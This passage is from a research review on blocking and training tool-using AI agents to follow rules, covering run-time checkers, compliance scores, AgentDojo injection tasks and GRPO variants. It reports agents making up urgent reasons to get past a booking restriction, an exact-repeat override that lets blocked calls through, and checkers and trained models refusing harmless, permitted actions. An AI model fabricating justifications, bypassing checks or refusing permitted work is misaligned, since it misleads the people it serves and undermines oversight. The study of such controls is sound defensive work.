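An agent can also stall if the block offers no alternative. In one of Anand and colleagues' flight-booking runs, a language-model judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it wrongly required the customer to confirm them first. In another task, a traveller asked for business class on a short flight, which the company allows only for urgent business. A rule-based checker blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy class, and 5 runs ended with no flight booked.

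Explaining why a request was rejected can also lead an agent to make up facts. Without a checker, the booking tool itself rejected the business-class request and mentioned the exception for urgent business, and agents then often invented an urgent reason. Anand and colleagues' program instead proposes the same booking in economy class, and accepts an urgent reason only if the traveller gave one.

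With this guidance, GPT-5.4 mini completed 40% of τ²-bench retail tasks correctly in all five attempts, up from 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

### One specification for scoring, blocking and training

*AgentLTL*, published in July 2026, uses the same written rules to score finished runs, block tool calls and train a model. Its rule language has three parts. Basic statements describe tool calls, including their order, count, arguments and results. Temporal operators connect these statements across steps. Quantifiers such as "for all" apply a rule to a whole set of values from the run, so a designer can require the agent to process every number that an earlier call returned.

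The benchmark consists of synthetic arithmetic tasks with generic tool names, and the correct runs take from 2 to 50 tool calls. A program derives the rules for each task from its correct run and sorts them into six layers:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the required branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | The agent copied the given values correctly | 1.5 |
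| Overall order | The whole sequence of calls was in order | 4 |
| Order of pairs | Particular calls came before others | 3 |
| Number of calls | The agent called each tool the required number of times | 3 |
| Exact arguments | All values were right, including calculated ones | 1 |

The compliance score is

score = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Exact arguments have a low weight because one arithmetic mistake can make many later values wrong.

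This score gives partial credit for following rules, so it allows the same trade-offs as other partial credit. Suppose the refund task has six rules of weight 3, one for each required step and one for "never refund before verification". Run A scores 1, run B 0.83, run C 0.67 and run D 0.33. Run B issued an unverified refund but still scores higher than run C, as it did under the weighted sum described earlier. The ordering rule would need a weight above 6 for run C to score higher than run B.

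The enforcement test compared three settings, with 360 runs per model in each. In the baseline, nothing interfered with the agent. In the warning setting, the checker blocked any call that broke a rule and explained why. In the termination setting, the checker also ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows average compliance scores.

| Model | Baseline | Block and warn | Block, then terminate |
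|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, while the share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 points on average. Termination was the worst setting for three models according to these figures, although the paper's text gives four. A run that ends early also misses required calls, and each missing call counts as a broken rule, so the low scores under termination don't necessarily mean more forbidden actions.

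The warning setting also lets a call through if the agent immediately repeats it exactly, because the checker treats the repeat as a deliberate override. The agents rarely used this override, but a shop couldn't allow it for unverified refunds.

The training test used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 300 simpler examples. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was the correctness of the answer, and a quarter was the similarity between the agent's calls and those in the correct run. On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, accuracy rose by 38 points, from 3 correct answers to 18, and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy rose by a similar amount on familiar patterns with new tool names. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9, because the untrained model had often cycled through tools without making progress.

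These gains are large, but the main comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score rather than the other two rewards. A score of 0.803 means that broken rules accounted for about a fifth of the total weight. The trained model would still need a run-time block for any rule it must never break.

### Training on the blocker's decisions

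A checker that blocks calls also records what it refused. Yu's Policy-Verified Self-Training, from October 2026, uses these decisions as training data. The agent attempts each task several times. The first stage keeps only the runs that succeed without a call the checker would deny, and trains the model to imitate them. The second stage pairs a compliant run with a violating run of the same task, cut off just after the denied call, and trains the model to prefer the compliant one.

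The table shows how often Qwen3-8B broke a rule on new AgentDojo tasks, which contain malicious instructions, with the checker switched off.

| Training | Runs with a violation (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| Imitate successful runs | 30.8 |
| Imitate successful runs with no denied call | 28.8 |
| Then prefer them to failures without a violation | 31.9 |
| Then prefer them to any failures | 20.2 |
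| Then prefer them to runs with a denied call | 10.3 |

The filter added little, because most successful runs were already compliant. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from the second stage, which showed the model which actions to avoid. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Some of what the model learned also transferred to other kinds of tasks. After it was trained only on banking and travel tasks, its violations on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. But part of the overall gain came from the model avoiding restricted tools even when it was allowed to use them, as described earlier.

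Yu recommends keeping the checker on after training. It intervened in 39.2% of the original model's runs but only 8.8% of the trained model's. Blocking violations without training had lowered task completion from 35.5% to 32.2%, so fewer interventions may also mean fewer interrupted tasks.

### Leaving violating runs out of the comparison

A penalty sets a price for breaking a rule, and a good enough result can pay it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue that a mandatory rule should instead determine which runs are compared at all. Compliant runs compete only with each other:

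advantage of a compliant run = (reward − mean of compliant runs) / standard deviation of compliant runs

A violating run gets a separate negative advantage with a magnitude of λ times the size of the violation. The run still affects training, but its success earns no reward and doesn't raise the average to which compliant runs are compared.

Take the four refund runs again, with λ = 0.5 and each violation counted as 1:

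| Run | Ordinary GRPO with a penalty | Violating runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| A: all steps, in order | +1.16 | +0.71 |
| B: all steps, refund before verification | +0.39 | −0.50 |
| C: first three steps only | −0.39 | −0.71 |
| D: look-up and unverified refund only | −1.16 | −0.50 |

Run B now has a negative advantage for any λ above 0. However, training discourages the harmless run C more than run B unless λ is above 0.71, so the designer still has to choose the weight carefully.

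The method also needs compliant runs to compare. If an agent follows the rules in 20% of its runs, about half of all groups of eight contain fewer than two compliant runs. No run in such a group has a positive advantage, so training can discourage violations but can't reinforce a better alternative.

The evidence for this proposal is still limited. Li, Ma and colleagues replayed recorded conversations and chose among rules for removing private information, but they didn't train an agent with the formula.

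### What using both would require

Training and run-time blocking complement each other if training reduces forbidden attempts and the block stops the rest. The block can also run during training. In a simulated world with lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a shielded agent earned high rewards early with few violations, while an unshielded agent learned the task but kept breaking the safety rule.

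Attempting an action that the run-time check blocks should still reduce the agent's reward. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop trying and may come to depend on the block. *SiLR* (2026) uses the same verifier to admit actions at run time and to score steps in training.

If training and the run-time block use the same rule, they also share its mistakes. A check that wrongly refuses legitimate payments blocks them at run time and, in training, teaches the agent not to attempt them. The number of blocked actions then falls, which looks like progress. Yu suggests first replaying the untrained agent's runs and looking for refusals of actions that the user requested. The designer should also measure violations with a separately written check, because an agent trained on one check's decisions may keep committing the violations that check misses.

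The designer also has to decide what happens after a refusal. The agent needs a reason and a permitted next step, and after a few failed attempts the case should go to an employee. *AgentLTL* warns that stopping a run partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, for instance if the shop has sent a refund but not recorded it.

Finally, the block has to cover every way the agent can break the rule. In the 4,979 conversations that Li, Ma and colleagues replayed, filtering only the final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but private information still leaked somewhere in 68.8% of conversations, mostly through messages between agents. Checking those messages and the shared memory as well reduced the total to 5.7%. Rules about what an agent tells a customer are harder to enforce this way. Anand and colleagues' program, for example, checks only tool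 calls. Training may have to prevent most false promises and misleading explanations.
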